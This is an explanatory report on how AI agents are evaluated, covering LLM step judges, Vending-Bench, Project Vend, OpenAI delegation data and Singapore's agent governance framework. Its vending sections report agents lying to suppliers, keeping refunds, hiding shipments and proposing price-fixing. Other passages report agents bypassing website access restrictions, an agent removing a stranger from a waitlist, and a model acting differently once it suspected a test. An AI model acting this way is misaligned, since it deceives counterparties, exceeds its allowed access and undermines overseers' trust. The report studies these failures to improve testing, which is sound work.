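
A final-state check can detect a failed run but doesn't locate the error that caused it. Reading every failed run takes people a long time, so many researchers and deployers give the job to a language model. Fan and colleagues tested how well this works. They collected 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps. Two human experts independently labelled the steps, using the three labels described earlier. The experts agreed on 89% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then had twenty models label the same steps and compared the results with the experts' final labels.

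The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the step labels, but a judge that marked every step as correct would have matched about 63%. Gemini correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of the runs.

Finding the first error is harder because a judge can recognise the later damage without seeing where it began. In the lamp example, a judge could wrongly accept the lookup but label the other four steps correctly. Its labels would be 80% accurate, but it would miss the one mistake the shop needs to fix.

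Models also tended to label too many steps as correct, which is dangerous if a deployer relies on them to approve an agent's work. In one run, an agent accepted a customer's claim without using a tool to verify it. The conversation could continue smoothly after such a step, so a judge that looks only for obvious faults could miss it. Models had particular trouble with neutral steps. The value of a search, for example, often becomes clear only later, when the agent either uses the result or doesn't.

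The share of correct steps is also a poor way to compare agents. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents in the collection but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it made many more mistakes.

These results matter for the earlier studies because Wang and colleagues relied on Claude to find the first error, and Li and Cai relied on GPT-5.6 Terra to find every error. GPT-5.6 Terra is newer than the models Fan and colleagues tested and may be more accurate. Li and Cai averaged three judgements, but averaging, like voting, can't remove a consistent bias.

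Imperfect step labels can still be useful. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning took the first attempt it judged successful, the answer was right 56.6% of the time. When it also used its step labels to choose among the attempts it judged successful, accuracy rose to 64.2%. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. These results depend on how well a judge ranks attempts, and a judge can rank them well even if it mislabels many steps.

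Before relying on a judge for diagnosis, a deployer can test it on errors whose location is known. The refund shop could take the records of 50 successful runs, change one detail in each, such as the order number or amount, and see how often the judge finds the altered step. The shop should also include unaltered runs to see how often the judge reports a nonexistent error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the shop should also test the judge on a sample of real failures labeled by people.

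## Testing the whole agent: simulated and real shops

Unlike a refund agent, which finishes each request within minutes and starts the next one afresh, an agent that runs a shop has to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes. An order it forgets on Monday can leave a shelf empty on Friday. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has tested agents on this work both in a simulation and in real shops. The job is much the same in each: find suppliers, order stock, set prices and make a profit. In its 2023 white paper, OpenAI advised testing agents in conditions close to deployment, and comparing the simulated and real trials can show what a deployer gains and risks by doing so.

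### The simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a 12-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. The agent had to email suppliers, order products, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent stood in for the person who would do the physical work. Each action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning.

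The agent's emails stayed inside the simulation. When it wrote to a real wholesaler, software looked up the wholesaler's products online and GPT-4o wrote the reply. The simulation used a formula to calculate what customers bought. GPT-4o set each product's normal price, usual daily sales and *price elasticity*, which determines how strongly sales react to price. For example, if ten cans a day sell at $2 and the elasticity is −1.5, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The software then adjusted sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and added some random variation.

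A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later. Its score was its final net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person did the same job through a chat window for five hours, with no more preparation than the models had.

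### Large differences between runs

These are some of the results from February 2025:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
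| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

The models are long outdated, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the way the runs failed is still useful to anyone designing a long test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money on average than the person, yet it ended with more than its starting $500 in only three of five runs. In its best run, it tracked each product's stock and daily sales and detected that sales were higher at weekends, which the person had missed.

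The average can be unlike any of the individual runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without making a sale, so each ended with between $476 and $500. Since the average was $572, the fifth run must have ended with between about $860 and $955, slightly more than the person made.

Many of the failures began with a small misunderstanding about delivery dates. After an order, the supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods were already in storage, although they might arrive later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error message because the goods weren't there. A person could have waited a few hours and checked again.

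Several agents instead treated the error as a disaster. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent reported a system failure to executives who did not exist and announced that it had closed the business. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI about a theft and then refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and sent the supplier daily legal threats until the agent ran out of money. In one o3-mini run that also began with a delivery still in transit, the agent later typed its commands as ordinary text, which the software could not carry out, for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

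The agents would probably have passed a subtask test for each part of this job. A test of restocking would normally begin with goods in storage, and a test of reading emails would ask for the delivery date, which the agents got right. The long run was useful because it produced a situation that nobody had thought to test. Now that the misunderstanding is known, a tester can write a case in which the delivery is due today, the storage is empty at eight in the morning, and the agent passes if it waits.

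A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and stopped running it. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date of an old email that it had tried to restock before the goods arrived, and it began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the models failed because their memory had filled up. Across nine models, they found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day when the memory filled and the day when sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled. The correlation is based on only nine averages, but when the researchers varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse.

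### Derailment and steady compounding

*The Horizon Gap* uses these results to argue that independent compounding is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. The survey says that long runs tend to either go well or derail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

Suppose a shop can make $10 a day for a year. One agent has a 10% chance each day of a slip that costs it that day's profit. It makes $3,285 on average, with about 95% of runs between $3,170 and $3,400. Another agent has a 10% chance of misunderstanding its first delivery and never selling anything, but makes no other mistakes. It also averages $3,285, but it makes $3,650 in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest.

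The first shop's owner can plan around the average, but the second shop's owner needs to know how often the business collapses. Making the agent slightly more careful on ordinary days would do little to help the second owner.

A split alone does not refute the p^n model, which also allows some runs to fail early while others finish. The model does assume that the risk is spread over the whole run, and this fits Gemini 1.5 Flash badly. If its failed runs count as zero days of sales, its successful run kept selling for about 75 days. Take "a few days" to mean five, and let u be the chance of getting through any five days without derailing. The chance that four runs out of five fail within five days and the other lasts 75 is then

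5 × (1 − u)^4 × u^15.

This is at most about 1 in 3,500 for any value of u. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the most extreme case in the table, so it exaggerates the pattern, but the risk was evidently much higher around the first deliveries than later.

An agent that got past the first delivery could still fail later. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling after 102 days, 82% of the way through its runs, and all the models used their tools less as time went on. A deployer would therefore want to supervise the first few deliveries closely and have ordinary software raise an alarm whenever sales stop for several days. Other research cited in *The Horizon Gap* found detectable warning signs in coding agents' records before they failed, so better alarms may be possible.

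Like pass^k, a count of derailed runs gives a deployer information that is missing from the average, but five runs are far too few to show that derailments are rare.

### Newer models and a harder simulation

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the test to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or send something other than what they promised. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end, so scores can't be compared with those of the first version, which counted unsold stock and ended after a fixed number of messages.

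In September 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The best models are good at finding low prices and keep using tools at the same rate all year, whereas the models of early 2025 slowed down.

The leaderboard can also rank models by geometric mean, which falls much further than the ordinary average when a single run collapses. If four runs end with $10,000 and one with $100, the average is $8,020 but the geometric mean is $3,981. For a deployer who can't tolerate a collapse, the geometric mean is more useful than the average, and the worst run is more useful still.

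Even a simulation becomes expensive when a tester needs many runs. A simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The 59 clean runs needed to rule out a 5% derailment rate would cost about $6,100 with GPT-6 Sol and $47,800 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs ran GPT-6 Sol six times, and six clean runs rule out only rates above 39%.

It is also hard to tell from the final balance why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending operations at several sites, therefore scores different parts of the work and tracks how performance changes over time.

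### The real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) reported on a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs. It was "a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets on top, and an iPad for self-checkout", and the staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit from popular wholesale products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had room to store about 30 of each product and was not supposed to order far more than that. It could search the web, take notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service.

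The shop lost money. Anthropic recalls in its second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) that employees goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The agent also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. daily.dev's summary, *Project Vend*, adds that the agent ignored profitable opportunities and let customers talk it into discounts.

Later agents did better with vending machines, though not everywhere. By August 2025, agents were running seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). But Futurism describes an agent that went broke running a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, although a second agent was supposed to act as its chief executive.

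The strongest models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and the wages of human staff. In the simulation, the agent has neither cost and pays $2 a day.

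The newest live trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is harder still because agents have to think up a business and try to make it profitable in the real world. In early December 2026, its page listed 15 businesses, including a print shop for funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Ten had sold nothing, and all 15 had lost money. These are early results, and new businesses often lose money at first. But an agent in the simulation starts with a machine that already has customers, so its balance is weak evidence that it could find customers itself.

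### Failures in the simulation and the real shop

The two tests revealed different weaknesses, largely because of who the customers were.

| | Vending-Bench (2025) | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2,000 messages | One simulated year | About a month |
| Runs | Five per model | Five or six per model | One |
| Customers | A formula | A formula, plus demands for refunds | Anthropic's employees |
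| Measure of success | Net worth | Bank balance | Profit |
| Typical failures | Misread deliveries, abandoned the business | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds | Sold below cost, gave in to customers |

Customers in the first simulation could only buy or not buy. An agent could still price badly, as GPT-4o mini did when it sold more than the person but charged too little. But customers couldn't ask for discounts, so even a perfect score would have given no evidence about whether an agent could be talked into them, the weakness that cost the real shop money.

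Anthropic's employees were not typical customers either. Many shoppers would never try to trick a shopkeeper into selling metal cubes at a loss, and some would try much harder to commit fraud. A one-month trial in one office can therefore reveal a weakness without showing how often it would matter in an ordinary shop.

Newer models in the simulation have the opposite fault. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In the September tests, Andon Labs caught all three new models lying to suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had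 paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The instructions are probably part of the explanation, because they state that Andon Labs will judge the agent "solely" on its bank balance. Refusing a refund leaves that balance higher than paying it, and deceiving a supplier doesn't reduce it unless the supplier finds out. In a real shop, either could lose the owner a customer or a supplier, or lead to a lawsuit. GPT-6 Sol had the second-highest balance on the leaderboard, so a deployer who chose an agent by profit alone could easily pick one that cheats. The deployer should count broken rules separately, as the Princeton researchers did with wrong refunds.

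The results also do not show that agents become steadily more dishonest as they improve. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games against other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 considered such schemes about thirty times and rejected them every time. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest balance, never lied.

### Realism and safety

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's letter to the FBI and Claude 3.5 Haiku's legal threats reached nobody because the shop was simulated, but in a live test real people would have received them. A tester can also restart a simulation from the same point, run many copies at once and give every model the same suppliers and weather. One real shop can run only one trial at a time, so 59 month-long trials would take nearly five years.

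Live access can cause harm even when the task looks innocuous. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some on sites run by US government agencies. For example, it had submitted a form that it should not have and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

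In most of these cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures work.

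Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but it notes that people give agents vague tasks every day. A test with precise limits is safer, but it gives less evidence of how an agent handles a vague task. A deployer can get that evidence by giving an agent the vague task in a sealed copy of the system, where a wrong action affects nobody.

Sealing off a test also limits it, because the agent meets only the websites and customers the tester has built. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in use. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the Vending-Bench paper, suspected that its suppliers were fake and traded so timidly that it came twelfth.

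Vending-Bench let the model look up real products online but sent its orders and emails only to simulated recipients. This compromise, which suits many agents, gave the model realistic information without letting it spend real money. It works only if the software blocks every way the agent could act outside the simulation, since an agent that can open web pages may also be able to submit forms on them.

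Andon Labs' real machines have different limits. Andon Labs may handle ordering and restocking at an agent's request, so a person sees at least some purchases before they happen. A small starting balance also limits the damage. The newsroom's agent could waste only its $1,000, not the rest of the newspaper's money.

The refund shop could combine these methods. It would first run the agent on copies of its 200 old complaints, with a simulated payment system and some simulated customers who argue, flatter and lie. If the agent did well, the shop could let it pay up to 50 real refunds a day, of at most $20 each. Even if every refund were wrong, the shop would lose at most $1,000 a day. These limits wouldn't stop the agent from promising a customer something the shop can't deliver, so an employee should also read its messages before they go out.

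## Benchmark scores and delegated work: OpenAI's researchers

In the tests described so far, someone designed the tasks. A company that already uses agents has another source of evidence, because it can look through the jobs its staff gave them and count how many the agents finished. OpenAI did this for its own researchers, who work with coding agents throughout the day. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often the agents completed a job without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

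| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates rose quickly but are far below what one would expect from METR's benchmark. METR puts the 50% horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, yet OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the jobs that would take a person between half a day and a day.

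### How OpenAI judged success

An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September with the subtitle "The view inside OpenAI", explains the method. The data cover most of the research organisation's use of coding agents. "Researcher" means anyone in that organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. An AI classifier judged from the sessions whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, without timing anyone.

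OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could establish, which can change the success rate a good deal. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 30 fail and 30 have an uncertain outcome. The reported rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The outcome of a bug fix is probably easier to establish than that of a suggestion for a new experiment, so the count may favour work that software can check.

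The time estimates add further error. If they are as rough as those of METR's experts, which can be off by a factor of four, a job in the two-to-four-hour group might take 45 minutes or 12 hours. Misplaced jobs make the groups' success rates look more alike than they are, because short jobs raise the long group's rate and long jobs lower the short group's.

OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed. A company that copies the approach should check the classifier's verdicts against people's, including on sessions with uncertain outcomes.

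### Why the average can mislead

Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. Task length may explain part of the difference, if serving code usually takes longer to write.

A team that gave its agent equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks would see an average of 52%, which is 27 percentage points below the figure for monitoring and 27 above the figure for serving code. Someone deciding whether to delegate serving code needs the 25% figure.

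Even a low success rate can be good enough if the work is cheap to check. Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours, and she spends c hours instructing the agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, she does the whole job herself. With a success rate of p, delegating saves time on average when

p × 3 > c.

The agent has to succeed only 11% of the time if c is 20 minutes, and 33% if c is an hour.

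| Agent's success rate | Average time with 20 minutes of checking | Average time with an hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 58 minutes | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| 46% | 1 hour 57 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 25% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

If checking takes an hour, delegating at a 25% success rate takes longer than doing the job without the agent, but a researcher who relied on the 46% average would expect to save 23 minutes. The calculation assumes that the researcher catches every failure and can't reuse any of the failed work. It also leaves out the cost of the agent. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October.

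METR recommends recording these times in practice, including how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. It warns that halving how often an agent needs help may not halve the human work, because a better agent will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out.

### Researchers choose what to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. The success rate can therefore rise even if the agents don't improve. For example, suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the tasks researchers delegate, and serving makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57%.

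The share of delegated jobs that an agent finishes can also fall while the agent improves. Suppose that in March a team delegates 50 clearly specified jobs and the agent finishes 30, or 60%. By October, a better agent finishes 45 of 50 such jobs, or 90%. The team now also trusts it with 50 vaguer jobs that people used to do, and it finishes 10 of those, which brings its overall rate down to 55%.

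OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes users of Codex, its coding agent, moving from short exchanges to longer and harder tasks as the product improved. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, estimate that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task worth more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These users are customers, but OpenAI reported in September that its own researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks. OpenAI's grouping of tasks by length partly corrects for this shift, though two three-hour jobs can still differ greatly in difficulty.

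A company can separate a change in the agent from a change in the work by holding the mix of tasks constant. It multiplies October's success rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of the tasks in March, then adds the results. In the monitoring example, this gives 41% in both months, which correctly shows no improvement. If the jobs within each kind have also become harder, the company has to save a sample of old jobs and give them to the new agent, with the files restored to their state before anyone did the work. METR (2025) did this for tests on real software projects, where each agent started from the same version of the code as the human developer.

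The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on similar data from Anthropic, argues that people can delegate whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, but keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. If so, an agent could finish every delegated task and still be unable to do a researcher's job. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

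### When a person steps in

OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November figures count only successes without intervention. If the September proportion also applied in March, when agents finished 13% of these tasks without help, counting successes with help would raise that figure to more than 26%. The two reports used different methods, so this estimate shows only roughly how much the definition of success matters.

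According to the summary of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026), agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". The 75% covers every task that the agent didn't complete without help. These aren't all necessarily failures, because the agent may have finished some after a researcher corrected it.

Counting only unaided successes may also reward guessing. An agent that is unsure which of two datasets to use can ask the researcher or guess. If the researcher's answer counts as an intervention, the agent gets credit for a correct guess but loses it for asking. The shop, however, might want its refund agent to ask an employee about an unclear policy. A deployer should therefore record at least four outcomes: finished alone, finished after asking a question, finished after a correction, and not finished.

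Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Its 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they can't be used to tell which company has the better agents.

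### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compares two estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The benchmark estimate takes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and converts it into a METR horizon. The other estimate uses OpenAI's report and Google's published data on its model Gemini 4 Argon.

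For matching models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough check. The calculation below assigns them lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges, and draws the two kinds of curve from METR's analysis through their success rates.

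| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, log-logistic curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 50% horizon, Weibull curve | 35 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon, log-logistic curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% horizon, Weibull curve | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Naam's 12 minutes falls between the two October estimates for 80%. But these are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours, and rough time estimates flatten the curve, which makes the extrapolations too low.

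The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is less convincing. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, where both estimates are firmer, the gap is about 18-fold, which is still very large but much smaller than 133-fold.

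Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The results from the two groups of tasks differ too much to confirm or rule this out. From March to October, the 80% horizon grew by about 30% on one curve and threefold on the other. The 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 to 5 months, not far from METR's 3.6 months, though the changes in what researchers delegated could have affected this rate too.

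### Why the two horizons need not match

Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between METR's original tasks and the work OpenAI's employees delegate. A large gap between two sets of tasks does not by itself mean that either measurement is wrong. In January, METR reported that models' horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, a larger gap than Naam's 33-fold one.

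Real work is often messier than a benchmark. METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, and none involved working back and forth with a person. METR also pointed out that developers can train their models on any task that software can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark designer would have to make gradable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which METR considers hard.

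Missing context can lower an agent's success rate and change the length of the task. In its 2025 tests on software projects, METR was confident that agents could solve the tasks without information that developers had exchanged by email or Slack. A researcher at OpenAI may leave out something everyone on the team knows when delegating a task. METR's human times come from people new to the project, according to its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). If a job takes a newcomer eight hours and a team member two, an agent's success on it counts towards an eight-hour horizon at METR but might count towards a two-hour one at OpenAI.

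The standards of success also differ. METR's tasks have a known solution or a scoring program, but a researcher can ask for something that turns out to be impossible, such as a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. Naam's critics raised this objection. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each group were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October success rates to 54% and 41%, and the log-logistic 80% horizon from 16 minutes to just over half an hour. At that rate, impossible tasks could explain a factor of two but not a factor of 33. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

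OpenAI's researchers and METR also choose tasks for different reasons. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and tries to make them equally fair to people and models. The researchers delegate tasks when they hope doing so will save them time.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that staff can hand over, and METR had also warned against doing so. According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are damaging and hard to detect. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the work and how much from the way each organisation measured it. To find out, OpenAI could take a random sample of its researchers' finished jobs, have METR's testers time people on them, and run the same agents on both those jobs and METR's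 tasks under the same rules for human help.

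## Deciding whether to deploy: Singapore's framework for AI agents

A company needs to know more than an agent's success rate to decide whether to deploy it. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong may suit a shop that sells socks but ruin one that sells diamonds. Someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable, which actions the agent may take alone and who checks the rest.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, advises organisations that build or buy AI agents on whether to deploy them. It published version 1.0 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, then released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

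The framework is not legally binding. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information presented it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and much of IMDA's text lists what organisations "should consider". Laws such as those on data protection still apply, and IMDA holds organisations accountable for what their agents do. The guidance may become stricter, as the broadcaster CNA reported in October in *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) that the government was strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents.

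### What to test before release

IMDA suggests testing four aspects of an agent's work. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | Does the agent complete the task accurately? | It refunds the right amount for the broken lamp |
| Policy compliance | Does it follow procedures and ask for approval when it should? | It passes a refund above its limit to an employee |
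| Tool use | Does it call the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order? | It confirms the customer's identity before it pays |
| Robustness | Does it cope with errors and unusual cases? | It doesn't pay twice when the payment system times out |

An agent can do its task and still fail the other tests. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that had to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only the user's booking could have missed the removal.

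IMDA therefore advises deployers to test the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, as well as the final output. If several agents work together, the deployer should test each one alone and then all of them together, because they may compete with each other or spread the effects of an attack on one of them. The test environment should be as close as possible to the live system, but IMDA warns that deployers have to weigh this realism against the danger of giving an agent real-world access too early.

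Google and three Singapore government agencies tested *computer-use agents*, which operate a screen much as a person does. One agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. The testers checked whether it left out personal details that the application didn't need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. According to its recorded reasoning, it sometimes classed the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. The two mistakes call for different instructions, and the testers could not have identified which one had occurred from the completed form alone.

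Another of IMDA's case studies shows how to test permissions. City Developments Limited, a property company, has an internal agent that should give employees only the information they are entitled to see. The testing firm Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. It logged in as restricted users and worked up to indirect questions, such as a property employee asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue, then compared the answers with those authorised users received. There are only 28 combinations of account and business area, so a tester can cover them all, which is rarely possible with free-form requests.

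### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends that organisations require human approval at important points, which can include:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
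- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

Taken literally, this list would require approval for every refund, because the agent makes a payment and sends a message each time. But IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every workflow at scale. It describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, though it doesn't explain how to choose that amount.

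The advice on testing is almost the same in both versions, though version 1.5 adds that deployers should check whether the same input produces consistent results. IMDA expanded its advice on human oversight much more. In version 1.0, it recommended regular audits of human oversight but gave no method. In version 1.5, it suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. It also suggests blocking an action by default if no reviewer is available.

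Version 1.5 also covers changes to an agent after release. A new model may require a full governance review, while a minor change to the instructions may need only a light one. Deployers should be careful with the lighter review, because the Princeton study found that a change of wording alone can lower an agent's accuracy.

### When a review is worth its cost

A deployer can choose the limit for approvals by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Let e be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the average loss per action is e × L. If the reviewer catches every error, the deployer pays c instead. A review is therefore worthwhile when

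e × L > c.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a review costs $3, or five minutes of an employee's time at $36 an hour. If a wrong refund costs the shop $500, the average loss per refund is $5, so a review saves $2 on average. If a wrong refund costs $50, the average loss is 50 cents, so a review costs $2.50 more than it saves. The break-even loss is the cost of a review divided by the error rate, c / e, or $300.

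Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only a share d of them, a review is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c.

For the $500 refund, the reviewer has to catch more than 60% of the errors to justify the $3 cost of the review. One who catches half of them saves the shop only $2.50 on average. Reviewers may also reject correct refunds. If they reject 2% of them, and each of these mistakes costs $20 in extra work and lost goodwill, they have to catch at least 68% of the errors.

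People tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right, which IMDA calls automation bias. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible warning sign. But at an error rate of 1%, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to reject in 100 cases. The shop can measure d more directly by sending the reviewer 50 refunds it knows are wrong, with payments disabled, and counting how many the reviewer stops.

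The loss also depends on whether the shop can undo the mistake. Suppose it recovers 90% of wrong $500 payments, at a cost of $10 per recovery. The average loss from an error is then 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $500, or $59. At a 1% error rate, a $3 review costs more than it would save, though it would be worth paying for if the shop couldn't recover any of the money.

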